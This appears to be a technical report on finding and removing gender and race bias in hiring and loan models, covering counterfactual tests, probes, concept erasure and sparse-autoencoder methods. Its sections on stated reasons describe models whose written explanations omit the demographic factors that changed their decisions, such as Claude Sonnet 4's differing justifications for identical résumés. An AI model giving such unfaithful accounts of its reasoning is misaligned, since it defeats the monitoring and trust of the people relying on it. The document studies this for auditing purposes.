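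| Pupils predicted to fail | School | IQ | Changing school reverses it | Changing IQ reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four girls | 2 | High | Yes | No |
| One boy | 2 | High | Yes | No |
| One boy | 1 | Low | No | Yes |
| One boy | 2 | Low | No | No |

Changing schools would help all four girls but only one of the three boys, so the PreCoF for school is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. The pupils' hobbies correlate with gender more strongly than school does, but hobbies score zero because the model does not use them. A plain search for correlations with gender would have wrongly singled out hobbies instead of school.

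The results were similar with data on real pupils. Girls had better average marks than boys, but more of them went to the school with lower marks. With gender as an input, the model predicted above-average marks for 61 per cent of boys and 57 per cent of girls. Removing gender widened the gap from about 4 percentage points to 11.5, and the measure again linked it to the school. The original model was directly biased against boys, three of whom would have had a better prediction as girls, so a swap test alone would have suggested that boys needed protection. But the model's use of the school disadvantaged girls.

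Removing a proxy does not always help. In a comparison of foreigners and locals in data on young offenders in Catalonia, the method picked out "national group", an obvious stand-in for being foreign. Removing it cut the gap in favourable predictions from 11.9 points to 1.0, while accuracy fell from 72.4 to 70.8 per cent. In the census data, the method picked out marital status, but removing it cut the gap only from 17.1 to 16.8 points. The data still contained a relationship field with the value "husband", which also indicates gender.

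The program tries every attribute, so a developer cannot choose a harmless explanation from several and hide the rest. Goethals, Martens and Calders go further in *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models* and suggest that independent auditors run the search. But the program changes only one attribute at a time, so it misses proxies that matter only in combination. For people far below the threshold, there may be no single change that would get them accepted. If this is true of most rejected women, few attributes will appear in their explanations, even if the model is heavily biased against them.

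### Varying many attributes at once

Swap tests measure the effect of gender but don't compare it with the effects of experience or skills. Researchers can do both by inventing profiles in which every attribute varies independently, then using a regression to estimate a weight for each attribute. In a *full factorial* design, every combination of attributes occurs equally often, which avoids the problem that correlated features caused for SHAP.

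Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, did this for Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. They work for Malt, a freelance marketplace, and based their profiles on French software developers. They combined 10,800 profiles with 16 project descriptions into 172,800 pairs and had the model rate each pair three times on a ten-point scale. First names suggested a European man, a European woman or an Arab man. The table shows how the average score changed when a profile differed from that of a strong European male candidate in one attribute.

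| Change | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Prefers remote work when the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| European woman's name | +0.002 |
| Arab man's name | +0.001 |

Neither effect of the names was statistically significant. A weighted sum of the attributes accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, so the weights describe the model's behaviour well, even though the model does not add up points.

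A model can score men and women by different rules even when the average effect of gender is near zero. To check for this, the researchers let each attribute's weight *w* become *w* + *d* for women, so that *d* measures how differently the attribute counts for them. The model penalised women more than men for asking for less than the offered rate and for lacking experience in the client's industry. It penalised women less for having too little experience, only a bachelor's degree or a high rate. These differences roughly cancelled out across the invented profiles, but they might not among real applicants. If women more often asked for low rates, for example, the extra penalty would affect them more often.

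Hoffmann and colleagues describe these as "fundamentally different evaluation criteria", which seems too strong for effects of this size. For instance, being an Arab man reduced the 2.25-point penalty for inexperience by 0.071 points, about 3 per cent. With so many scored pairs, even tiny differences can be statistically significant. Still, a few hundredths of a point could decide between two nearly equal candidates. Demographic attributes also had a larger effect when the model ranked profiles side by side, so an employer who ranks applicants cannot rely on the result for scores.

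### Résumés without names

Names carry much of the gender information in these tests, so employers might remove them. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models gave women higher scores than men in a Japanese corporate setting. Telling the models to ignore names and gender did not remove the effect, but deleting the names removed nearly all of it.

But real résumés contain other clues. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested these in Singapore in *Small Changes, Big Impact*. They wrote one neutral résumé for each of 100 real job descriptions, then added a short section listing languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. The additions suggested a man or a woman from one of four ethnic groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian. For example, one Chinese man led a robotics club and built computers, while one Chinese woman belonged to the Girl Guides and baked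 pastries. They made five versions of each résumé for each of the eight combinations of gender and ethnicity, giving 4,000 résumés plus the 100 originals. None had a name, and the job qualifications stayed the same.

Most of the added clues made it easier for Gemini 3 Flash to guess gender from the résumés. Without them, its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.47. Languages alone left the score unchanged, but adding activities raised it to 0.77, volunteering to 0.86 and hobbies to 0.98. Human volunteers scored 0.96. The researchers had deliberately chosen stereotypical clues, so ordinary résumés may reveal less.

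They then tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in two ways. In *direct comparison*, the model chose between a résumé with the additions and the neutral original, or declared a tie. If the additions made no difference, every group would win half the time. In *shortlisting*, the model scored each résumé separately from 1 to 100, and the researchers measured how often each group's résumés tied for the top score for the job. If the additions made no difference, every résumé for a job would tie for the top score.

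On average, the best and worst of the eight groups differed by 6.5 percentage points in direct comparison and 6.3 in shortlisting. Ethnicity accounted for most of the ordering, with the Chinese and Caucasian groups generally ahead of the Indian and Malay groups. Gender mattered less, but in shortlisting men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups, by 0.79 to 1.15 places out of eight. In direct comparison, men ranked above women among Chinese and Caucasian candidates but below them among Indian and Malay candidates. These are differences in rank, so they can't be used to work out how many more men than women would have been shortlisted.

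These results also don't establish that the models were reacting to gender, because a robotics club might suggest useful technical skills. To address this objection for ethnicity, Tan and colleagues tested four models on résumés that differed only in the languages listed, none of which the jobs required. The Chinese version won most often with all four models, leading the worst group by anywhere from less than 1 point to 13 points. The languages didn't indicate gender, so the gender result has no similar check. The type of job also seems to matter. In direct comparisons, 15 of the 18 models ranked Chinese men first for jobs with a gender-balanced workforce, but only four did for jobs held mostly by women.

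The direction of the gender effect is surprising because the tests with names favoured women. The studies used different models, jobs and countries, so this could be a coincidence. But one model could easily favour female names and also favour hobbies that are more common among men, much as the model of pupils' marks was biased in one direction through gender and in the other through school. A developer who swapped only names would see only the advantage for women.

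### A model's stated reasons as evidence

Language models can also explain their decisions in words, and there is a reasonable case for treating these explanations as evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and each new word depends on those already written, so the reasoning can be part of how the model reaches its decision. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work arguing that models need this written reasoning for sufficiently complex tasks, which makes it useful for monitoring. Reading it also takes little effort and may reveal a bias that nobody had thought to test for.

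The argument is weaker for hiring, because deciding whether to interview someone may not be complex enough to require written reasoning. All 18 models in the Singapore study could reach a decision without writing any reasons. Even when a model does need written reasoning, the text may leave out something that influenced its decision.

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for such omissions in seven models released in 2025. They used a language model to suggest, from 30 sample cases, attributes that might affect decisions. For each attribute, a program wrote two versions of many cases, one with the attribute strengthened and one with it weakened or removed, and ran the model under test on both. The researchers then counted the decisions that changed in each direction, as in the example of 1,336 résumés above. They used another language model to check whether the reasoning in those changed cases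 gave the attribute as a reason. If it did in no more than 30 per cent of them, and the attribute's effect on decisions was statistically significant, the researchers recorded an *unverbalized bias*.

The hiring test used 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions that Karvonen and Marks had assembled for an earlier study. The program changed only names, pronouns and similar markers. Five of the seven models had an unverbalized bias in favour of women, inviting them to interview at a rate about 3 to 5 percentage points higher than men. All the résumés were for software engineering, so the same models might behave differently for nursing.

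Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions at a rate 3.7 percentage points higher than others with the same finances. In one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, it rejected one and approved the other. The explanation for the rejection was a high ratio of debt to income, while the explanation for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation gave religion as a factor. Across all the decisions that changed with religion, only 12.4 per cent of the responses gave it as a factor. Each explanation looks sensible by itself, so a reviewer who saw only one would have no reason to suspect bias.

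The language model that checked the reasoning agreed with human judgements 84 per cent of the time, and its errors more often caused the method to miss a bias than to report a false one. The researchers also tested the method on a model instructed to apply certain biases, either openly or without mentioning them. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. However, it can only find biases that a person or a model has suggested testing.

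Training a model to reason at length does not seem to solve the problem of unverbalized bias. Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of these biases in loan decisions by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and by a related model without this training. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics much more often than the other models. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5 per cent of its responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. But mentioning an attribute does not prove that it influenced the decision. Grok's responses counted an applicant's background as a benefit in university admissions but called such details irrelevant in loan decisions.

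Asking for reasons might still make decisions fairer, even if the reasons are inaccurate. Tan and colleagues tested this by asking for two or three sentences of explanation before each verdict. In the table, the gap is the difference between the groups with the best and worst results. Distance from ideal is the difference between the average result and the result expected if the additions had no effect. Both run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

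| Measure | No reasons | With reasons | Models that improved | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, direct comparison | 0.065 | 0.072 | 9 | 9 |
| Gap, shortlisting | 0.063 | 0.072 | 8 | 10 |
| Distance from ideal, direct comparison | 0.201 | 0.222 | 6 | 12 |
| Distance from ideal, shortlisting | 0.702 | 0.759 | 9 | 9 |

All four averages got slightly worse, but on three of the measures the models split almost evenly between improving and worsening, and none of the splits was statistically significant. Asking for reasons therefore did not reliably reduce bias, but the data do not show that it increased bias either. Gerszberg and colleagues also found no consistent improvement in their older models, though asking for reasons made those models less likely to hire anyone, by 15 to 40 per cent depending on the prompt and the type of name.

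A stated reason that mentions gender is worth investigating, but a reason that omits it is poor evidence that gender did not affect the model's output. Comparing explanations for two candidates who differ only in stated gender is more informative. If a two-year career break appears as a serious concern for Anna and a minor one for Adam, the contrast suggests bias even though neither explanation mentions gender. Because a model's wording can vary from run to run, a developer would need to see the same contrast across many pairs.

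## Finding and removing gender inside a model

A model's written reasons can leave out gender even when gender changed the decision. Developers with access to the model's internals can examine its activations instead. To test whether the decision relies on gender without rewriting any text, they can also alter the activations partway through the calculation and let the model finish.

### Probes and concept directions

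A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, here gender, from a model's activations. Training the probe does not change the model. If the probe predicts gender better than chance on new texts, the activations contain gender information.

The simplest probe uses only the average activations of two groups. Real activations consist of hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activations average (5, 5) for biographies of women and (9, 2) for biographies of men. Subtracting the women's average from the men's gives (4, −3), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives *u* = (0.8, −0.6). This is a *concept direction* for gender, a direction along which the activations vary with gender.

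A biography's *projection* onto *u* is its position along this direction. A biography with activations (10, 5) has a projection of 0.8 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 5. The women's mean has a projection of 1 and the men's mean 6, so a probe with its threshold halfway between them, at 3.5, would classify this biography as a man's.

Researchers can edit the activations in two ways. *Removal* subtracts the whole projection, here 5 × *u*, which leaves (6, 8) with a projection of 0. *Re-centring* subtracts only 1.5 × *u*, which moves the projection to the midpoint and leaves (8.8, 5.9). Applying either edit to every biography makes all the projections equal, so the probe stops working. But the model's later layers were trained on unedited activations. A projection of 0 is below the women's average, so after removal those layers may process every biography as a woman's, or as unlike anything in the training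 data. Re-centring puts every biography between the two groups.

A successful probe does not show that the model relies on gender. Suppose the next layer calculates a score for "surgeon" by adding 0.6 times the first number to 0.8 times the second. The biography at (10, 5) scores 10, and it still scores 10 after removal moves it to (6, 8), so this model does not use the gender direction. If another model used the first number alone as its score, removal would lower the score from 10 to 6. The probe is equally accurate for both models because their activations are the same, so only an intervention such as removal can distinguish them. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), a paper on erasing concepts from activations, notes that probes and interventions often disagree.

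An intervention can also mislead if the direction it removes contains more than gender. If most men in the sample were surgeons and most women were nurses, the difference between the men's and women's means would mix gender with occupation. Removing that direction could then change the "surgeon" score even in a model that used only medical vocabulary.

### Debiased word embeddings

Researchers first tried to remove gender directions from word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers, with similar lists for words that people use in similar ways. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that embeddings trained on news articles completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They calculated a gender direction from ten pairs of words such as "he" and "she", and removed it from every word except those that refer to gender by definition,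 such as "mother" and "queen". They also made each neutral word equally close to both members of dozens of gendered pairs. Afterward, the neutral words had no bias as the researchers measured it, by projection onto the gender direction.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that much of the gender information remained after debiasing. They took the 500 neutral words that had leaned most strongly towards each gender before debiasing, and used a standard algorithm to sort the debiased versions into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original leanings 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent before debiasing. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 strongly gendered words also predicted the leanings of 4,000 others with 88.9 per cent accuracy.

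The gender information remained because removing one direction hardly changes how similar most words are to each other. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg warned that a résumé classifier could learn from such words to favour men. But their tests used the most strongly gendered words in the vocabulary, and measured gender information rather than its effect on any decision.

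Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, tested how debiasing word embeddings affects a classifier's decisions. They trained neural networks to sort the biographies in Bias in Bios into 28 occupations, using ordinary embeddings, debiased embeddings, or ordinary embeddings of text with explicit gender indicators deleted. They also tried a stronger form of debiasing that treats every word as neutral, so that paired words such as "he" and "she" get the same embedding. They then trained a probe to predict gender from the activations of each network's last internal layer.

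| Input | Occupation accuracy | Average true positive rate gap | Probe accuracy for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 81.8% | 0.091 | 86% |
| Debiased embeddings | 80.7% | 0.119 | 88% |
| Scrubbed text | 80.4% | 0.070 | 68% |
| Strongly debiased embeddings | 81.7% | 0.069 | 66% |

The original debiasing method made the gap almost a third wider. Prost and colleagues think this happened because it made gender easier to detect. About 95 per cent of the words in a biography are neutral, and in ordinary embeddings their small, erratic gender components partly mask the clear signal from words such as "she". Debiasing removed this noise and left the signal. In support of this explanation, they found that the average gender component of all the words in a biography barely separated women from men, while the average for gender-specific words separated them clearly.

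Giving pairs such as "he" and "she" the same embedding achieved half of strong debiasing's improvement on its own, reducing the gap to 0.080. Removing the gender direction from every word without merging the pairs instead widened the gap to 0.103, probably because "he" and "she" still differed in other ways. Merging the pairs is close to scrubbing, except that the network still receives a pronoun and the sentence stays intact. This may be why strong debiasing lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, while scrubbing lowered it by 1.4. The two methods' gaps, 0.069 and 0.070, are too similar to show which works better.

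Across these four networks, the gap was wider where the probe predicted gender more accurately, but four networks are too few to establish a rule. Even after strong debiasing, the probe predicted gender correctly about two-thirds of the time.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Later methods came with a mathematical guarantee. LEACE edits activations so that women and men have exactly the same mean, while changing the activations as little as possible on average. In the first two-number example, removal also gives both groups the same mean, (4.2, 5.6), but LEACE looks for the smallest edit that will do this. The formula is

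*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁻¹*PW*(*x* − μ)

where *x* is the original activation and μ is the overall mean. *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* keeps only the part along the gender direction, and *W*⁻¹ undoes the rescaling. The formula subtracts the result, which moves everyone to the overall mean along that direction, much as re-centring moves everyone to the midpoint.

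A linear classifier bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the activations. If the mean activations are the same for women and men, every weighted sum has the same average for both groups. Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear classifier trained in the usual way can then do better than giving everyone the same probability of being a woman. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this guarantee covers the data used to calculate the edit and does not automatically extend to new data.

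A non-linear classifier may still recover gender after linear erasure. Suppose half of the women have an activation of 4 and half have 6, while every man has 5. Both groups average 5, so a linear probe learns nothing, but the rule "a woman unless the activation is 5" is always right. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) extended linear erasure to certain families of non-linear classifiers and tested it on gender. A neural network with a single hidden layer still recovered gender with 97 per cent accuracy after every version of the erasure that the researchers used.

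Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to match the two groups' whole distributions, not just their means. Their method lets developers choose how many dimensions to remove. Removing more dimensions erases more gender information but also more of the other information. They describe non-linear erasure as still largely an open problem. EleutherAI, the research group behind LEACE, warns that a variant of LEACE that uses each person's true gender during the edit can increase the gender information available to non-linear classifiers.

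Linear classifiers can also remain unfair after linear erasure. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to edit the biography activations fed to an occupation classifier, and the true positive rate gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they refitted the classifier to the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement.

A likely reason is that LEACE equalises the mean activations of all women and all men, while the true positive rate gap compares women and men in the same occupation. Suppose 80 of 100 men are surgeons and 20 are nurses, while 20 of 100 women are surgeons and 80 are nurses. The first activation is 10 for surgeons and 0 for nurses, and the second is 10 for women and 0 for men. The men's mean is (8, 0) and the women's is (2, 10). The only weighted sum with the same average for both groups, apart from multiples of it, is the first activation plus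 0.6 times the second. After erasure, people differ only in this sum.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons | 10 | 16 |
| Nurses | 0 | 6 |

Men and women now both average 8, but among surgeons alone or nurses alone, the values distinguish women from men. With some random variation added, a classifier would also confuse male surgeons (10) with female nurses (6) more often than female surgeons (16) with male nurses (0).

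He and colleagues proved that this problem is unavoidable whenever the task and the attribute are associated. Linear erasure across the whole population must either destroy the linear information about the task or leave the attribute linearly readable among people with the same task label. They confirmed the effect in four image models with 85 pairs of facial attributes. They did not test text, so it is only an inference that the effect explains the biography result. Their own method instead equalises the means within each task label. In the example, it would hide gender among surgeons and among nurses, but the overall means would still differ because more of the men are surgeons.

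### Sparse autoencoders and SHIFT

Erasure methods need gender labels, and they also remove other information that correlates with gender. A *sparse autoencoder* splits activations into parts that a person can inspect individually. It is a network that researchers train to rewrite each activation *x* as

*x* = *b* + Σ *f*ᵢ*v*ᵢ + error

where *b* is a constant, each *v*ᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, and *f*ᵢ is the feature's strength in the current text. Training minimises the error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, so only a few are active at once. Many of these features respond to something recognisable. In GPT-2, for example, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, describe a feature for words ending in "-self". It had a strength of 1.35 at "himself" in one sentence, and 0 when they replaced the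 word with "him".

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used such features to remove gender bias from a classifier, a procedure they called SHIFT. They first used Pythia-70M, a small language model, to train a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses. They deliberately chose an extreme case in which all the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every training example right from gender alone.

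The researchers first used a version of integrated gradients to estimate how much the classifier's output would change if they set each feature to zero, because testing every feature separately would have taken too long. This identified 67 influential features, which they inspected by hand, looking at the passages that activated each one most strongly and the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, such as those that promoted female-associated language in women's biographies, and switched them off. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased data with those features still off.

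They tested the classifier on biographies of equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. SHIFT raised accuracy from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent overall, and from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent for the group with the worst results. The share of the classifier's answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, where 50 would mean no relationship. Retraining then raised overall accuracy to 93.1 per cent and the worst group's to 89.0 per cent. A classifier trained on balanced data, which the researchers treated as an upper bound, reached 93.0 and 91.9 per cent. SHIFT with retraining came close to those figures without using any labelled biographies of female professors or male nurses.

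Unlike refitting after LEACE, retraining did not bring the bias back, even though gender still predicted every label in the training data. The remaining features therefore probably contained few easily usable clues to gender. However, telling professors from nurses is a much simpler task than sorting people into 28 occupations.

Yin and colleagues developed a faster successor called CircuitLasso. It finds influential features by fitting a linear model that predicts profession from the features in one layer, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. A person then chooses which features to switch off, as in SHIFT. On the largest model they tested, Gemma-2-9B, finding the features took 107 seconds instead of 908, not counting human inspection.

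They compared both methods with two simpler baselines. Concept bottleneck probing trains a classifier on how closely each text matches a set of concepts, and sparse probing trains one on a few autoencoder features. The table shows percentage accuracy on balanced test data.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3 | 90.1 | 94.7 |
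| Sparse probing | 84.0 | 90.5 | 95.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 72.8 | 77.1 |
| CircuitLasso | 90.5 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| SHIFT, retrained | 93.1 | 94.2 | 96.0 |
| CircuitLasso, retrained | 94.2 | 95.1 | 96.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.1 | 95.7 |

Without retraining, SHIFT worked much less well on the larger models. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a score for how much of the distance to the upper bound a method covers:

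(accuracy after switching features off − original accuracy) / (upper bound − original accuracy)

By this score, SHIFT covered 86 per cent of the distance on Pythia-70M but only 13 per cent on Gemma-2-2B. Gender was no longer the main problem on Gemma-2-2B, since the classifier's accuracy on gender had dropped to 51.6 per cent. Switching off the features had probably also disrupted what the classifier used to recognise professions, and retraining repaired the damage.

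Both baselines train a classifier after filtering the information, so the fairer comparison is with the retrained versions of SHIFT and CircuitLasso. Those versions beat the baselines by about 4 to 5 points on Gemma-2-2B but by only 1 to 2 on Gemma-2-9B. Retrained CircuitLasso slightly exceeded the supposed upper bound on two of the models, so training on balanced data does not set a strict limit.

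The human judgement in SHIFT takes time, so *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) tried using a language model instead. Scores with and without the language model's filter correlated at 0.81. But this automated version first ranks features by their relation to a known unwanted signal, so it loses one of SHIFT's main advantages, letting a person discover an unwanted signal without knowing in advance what to look for.

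Some features would be hard for anyone to judge. For example, a feature for words about childbirth might indicate gender in one nurse's biography and a job in midwifery in another's. The person judging them also sees only what the autoencoder captures. In Marks and colleagues' experiments, its error accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variation in activations. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated SHIFT with autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, and found additional features that explained part of the general autoencoder's error.

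### Résumé tests with realistic details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied concept directions to general-purpose language models that screened job applicants. They tested commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and four open models. Newer models have since replaced all of these. They took real résumés from information technology workers, changed the names to suggest a Black or white woman or man, and asked the models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate, and the main results are averages over the four.

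With simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally, as in earlier studies. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the racial gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B, one of the open models, rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. The commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking them for brief reasoning first removed these gaps, but telling them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates brought the gaps back.

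The gaps reached as much as 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, although the gender gaps were generally smaller. A developer who had tested only the simple prompts would have missed these gaps. Karvonen and Marks suspected that language about diversity on Meta's careers page was responsible, but deleting it made little difference. Arcuschin and colleagues found a similar preference for women, but their result is not fully independent support because they used résumés from this study.

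Removing names did not solve the problem. The researchers added a line to anonymous résumés saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so this does not prove that the models were reacting to race. The best evidence that they were is that the gap shrank greatly when the researchers edited a race direction they had calculated from different texts.

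The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender in the justifications. The researchers also examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4, using its longer reasoning, changed its decision when the candidate's name and pronouns changed. Again, they found no mention of race or gender. In one example, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" with the same résumé. It described Williams's government and military experience as transferable, but cited the same background as a reason against Baker.

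### The midpoint edit and its cost

Karvonen and Marks then edited the open models' activations. They calculated directions for race and gender from a separate set of invented decision scenarios, using the difference between group means and adjusting for how much each number normally varies. While a model read a résumé, they re-centred its activations along both directions at every word and in every layer. For each direction, the calculation is

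*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*

where *v* is the activation, *v* · *u* is its projection onto the direction *u*, and *b* is the midpoint between the groups. This is the same operation that moved the biography from (10, 5) to (8.8, 5.9).

The remaining gaps were usually under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5, including in the tests with company details, strict selection and college names. Karvonen and Marks report that an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan removed only about half the racial bias in two smaller models and worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed. The new directions came from invented scenarios but still worked on real résumés, which is good evidence that they were not tied to one kind of prompt.

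The edit had drawbacks, which differed between models. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning, and the share of candidates each model recommended for interview in the realistic setting. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Recommended before | Recommended after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | 39.7 | 32.9 |
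| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | 79.6 | 79.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | 83.1 | 86.7 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | 53.5 | 67.0 |

Two of the models lost less than half a point on MMLU, but Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7 points. The researchers chose re-centring because, in early trials, removing the directions completely had damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they could not give valid answers.

The edit also changed how many candidates some models accepted. With simple prompts, which had shown little bias, no acceptance rate moved by more than 1.8 points. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's rate rose by 13.5 points. Correcting bias, which Karvonen and Marks give as the main reason for such changes, can hardly explain a rise this large. If a model favours one of two equally large groups by 12 points, raising the other to the same level adds only 6 points to the overall rate. Closing both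 a racial gap and a gender gap of that size by raising the lower group would add only 12. The edit therefore seems to have made Gemma-3 12B more lenient in general, and an employer would need to check whether it still chose suitable people.

This edit requires altering a model's activations, which people cannot do through a commercial model's public interface. The test with college names covered only clues to race, so it does not show whether editing the gender direction would neutralise clues such as the hobbies and volunteering in the Singapore study by Tan and colleagues.

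Karvonen and Marks also explored whether a model's internals could give early warning of bias that simple tests miss. They used sparse autoencoders to look for race and gender features that influenced a model's yes-or-no answers in those tests. Models with more of these features tended to have larger gaps in the realistic tests. But they had few models to compare and many possible ways to run the analysis, so they drew no firm conclusion. When they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent.

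## What can be found before a system goes live, and what cannot

To find gender bias before launch, a developer needs a suspected bias to test for, a way to tell women's cases from men's, enough cases of each, test inputs that resemble those in real use, and enough access to the model. If any of these is missing, a biased model can pass its tests.

### Labels, test inputs and access

Swap tests need no information about real people's gender, because the tester writes the names. Measuring disparity requires knowing applicants' gender, which many employers never ask. Software can guess gender from first names, but its mistakes hide part of the gap. Suppose a model selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the two groups are equally large, and the software mislabels one person in ten in each group. The people it labels as women are then 90 per cent women and 10 per cent men, and the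 model selects 41 per cent of them. The model selects 49 per cent of the people labelled as men, so a gap of 10 points looks like 8. The problem is worse when the software's failures are concentrated in particular groups. If it cannot classify names from some countries and the developer drops those applicants, the test cannot detect bias against women with such names.

Tests with unrealistic inputs can miss bias. Karvonen and Marks found gaps of up to 12 points that appeared only after they added details about the employer. Testing in only one language can also miss bias. A developer might remove names and pronouns from English résumés, find no gap, and then sell the system in Germany, where the job title "Ingenieurin" shows that an engineer is a woman.

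Access determines which tools a developer can use at all.

| What the developer has | What it allows |
|---|---|
| A file of past scores, with gender | Comparing results for women and men |
| The ability to run the model on any input | Swap tests, occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP |
| Gradients and activations | Gradient methods, probes, editing activations |
| The training data as well | Ranking training examples by influence |

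An employer who licenses a screening tool and receives only a ranked list can see that women rank lower, but not whether names, hobbies or career breaks are the cause. Training a stand-in model, as Jain and colleagues did for COMPAS, would not establish the cause either.

### Knowing what to look for

The need to suspect a particular fault in advance is the hardest to get around, since nobody can list every way a model might go wrong. Some people hoped that explanation tools would reveal faults nobody had thought of. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this on image models in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a tag a hospital prints on its images.

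To create such models, the researchers planted a shortcut (a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background) in the training images of only one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They also used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. They counted the model as defective if more than 85 per cent of these images moved to the class with the shortcut, and as sound only if fewer than 10 per cent did so for every shortcut and class. This check is a kind of swap test, and the researchers could run it only because they knew what they had planted.

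They then tried three types of explanation. Feature attribution produced heat maps of the important parts of an image. Concept activation measured how strongly a prediction depended on a concept the user had defined in advance, such as "tag". Training point ranking listed the training images that had most influenced a prediction.

The researchers measured the visual similarity of heat maps on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. The table gives the results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, using a plain gradient and a variant of it called guided backpropagation.

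| Measure | What the researchers compared | Better if | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Defective model's map of a tagged image, and a map marking only the tag | High | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Unknown signal | Defective and sound models' maps of an untagged image | Low | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Defective and sound models' maps of a tagged image | Low | 0.51 | 0.68 |

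When the tag was in the image, the maps usually highlighted it. But they also tended to highlight it for sound models that did not use it, so a developer might reject a good model. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the maps gave no dependable warning of an unknown shortcut. The scores for the unknown signal are hard to interpret, however. By the researchers' own rule of thumb, 0.37 is only weak similarity, so the two models' maps did differ. An engineer with one model and no sound version to compare it with could not use that difference.

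Concept activation raised fewer false alarms, and it detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them. It struggled with the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, the defective models looked like the sound ones. Training point ranking worked for all three shortcuts, as long as someone chose a test image containing the shortcut and recognised it in the training images.

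The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. They told only some participants about possible shortcuts. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings.

| Explanation | Uninformed, sound model | Uninformed, defective model | Informed, sound model | Informed, defective model |
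|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
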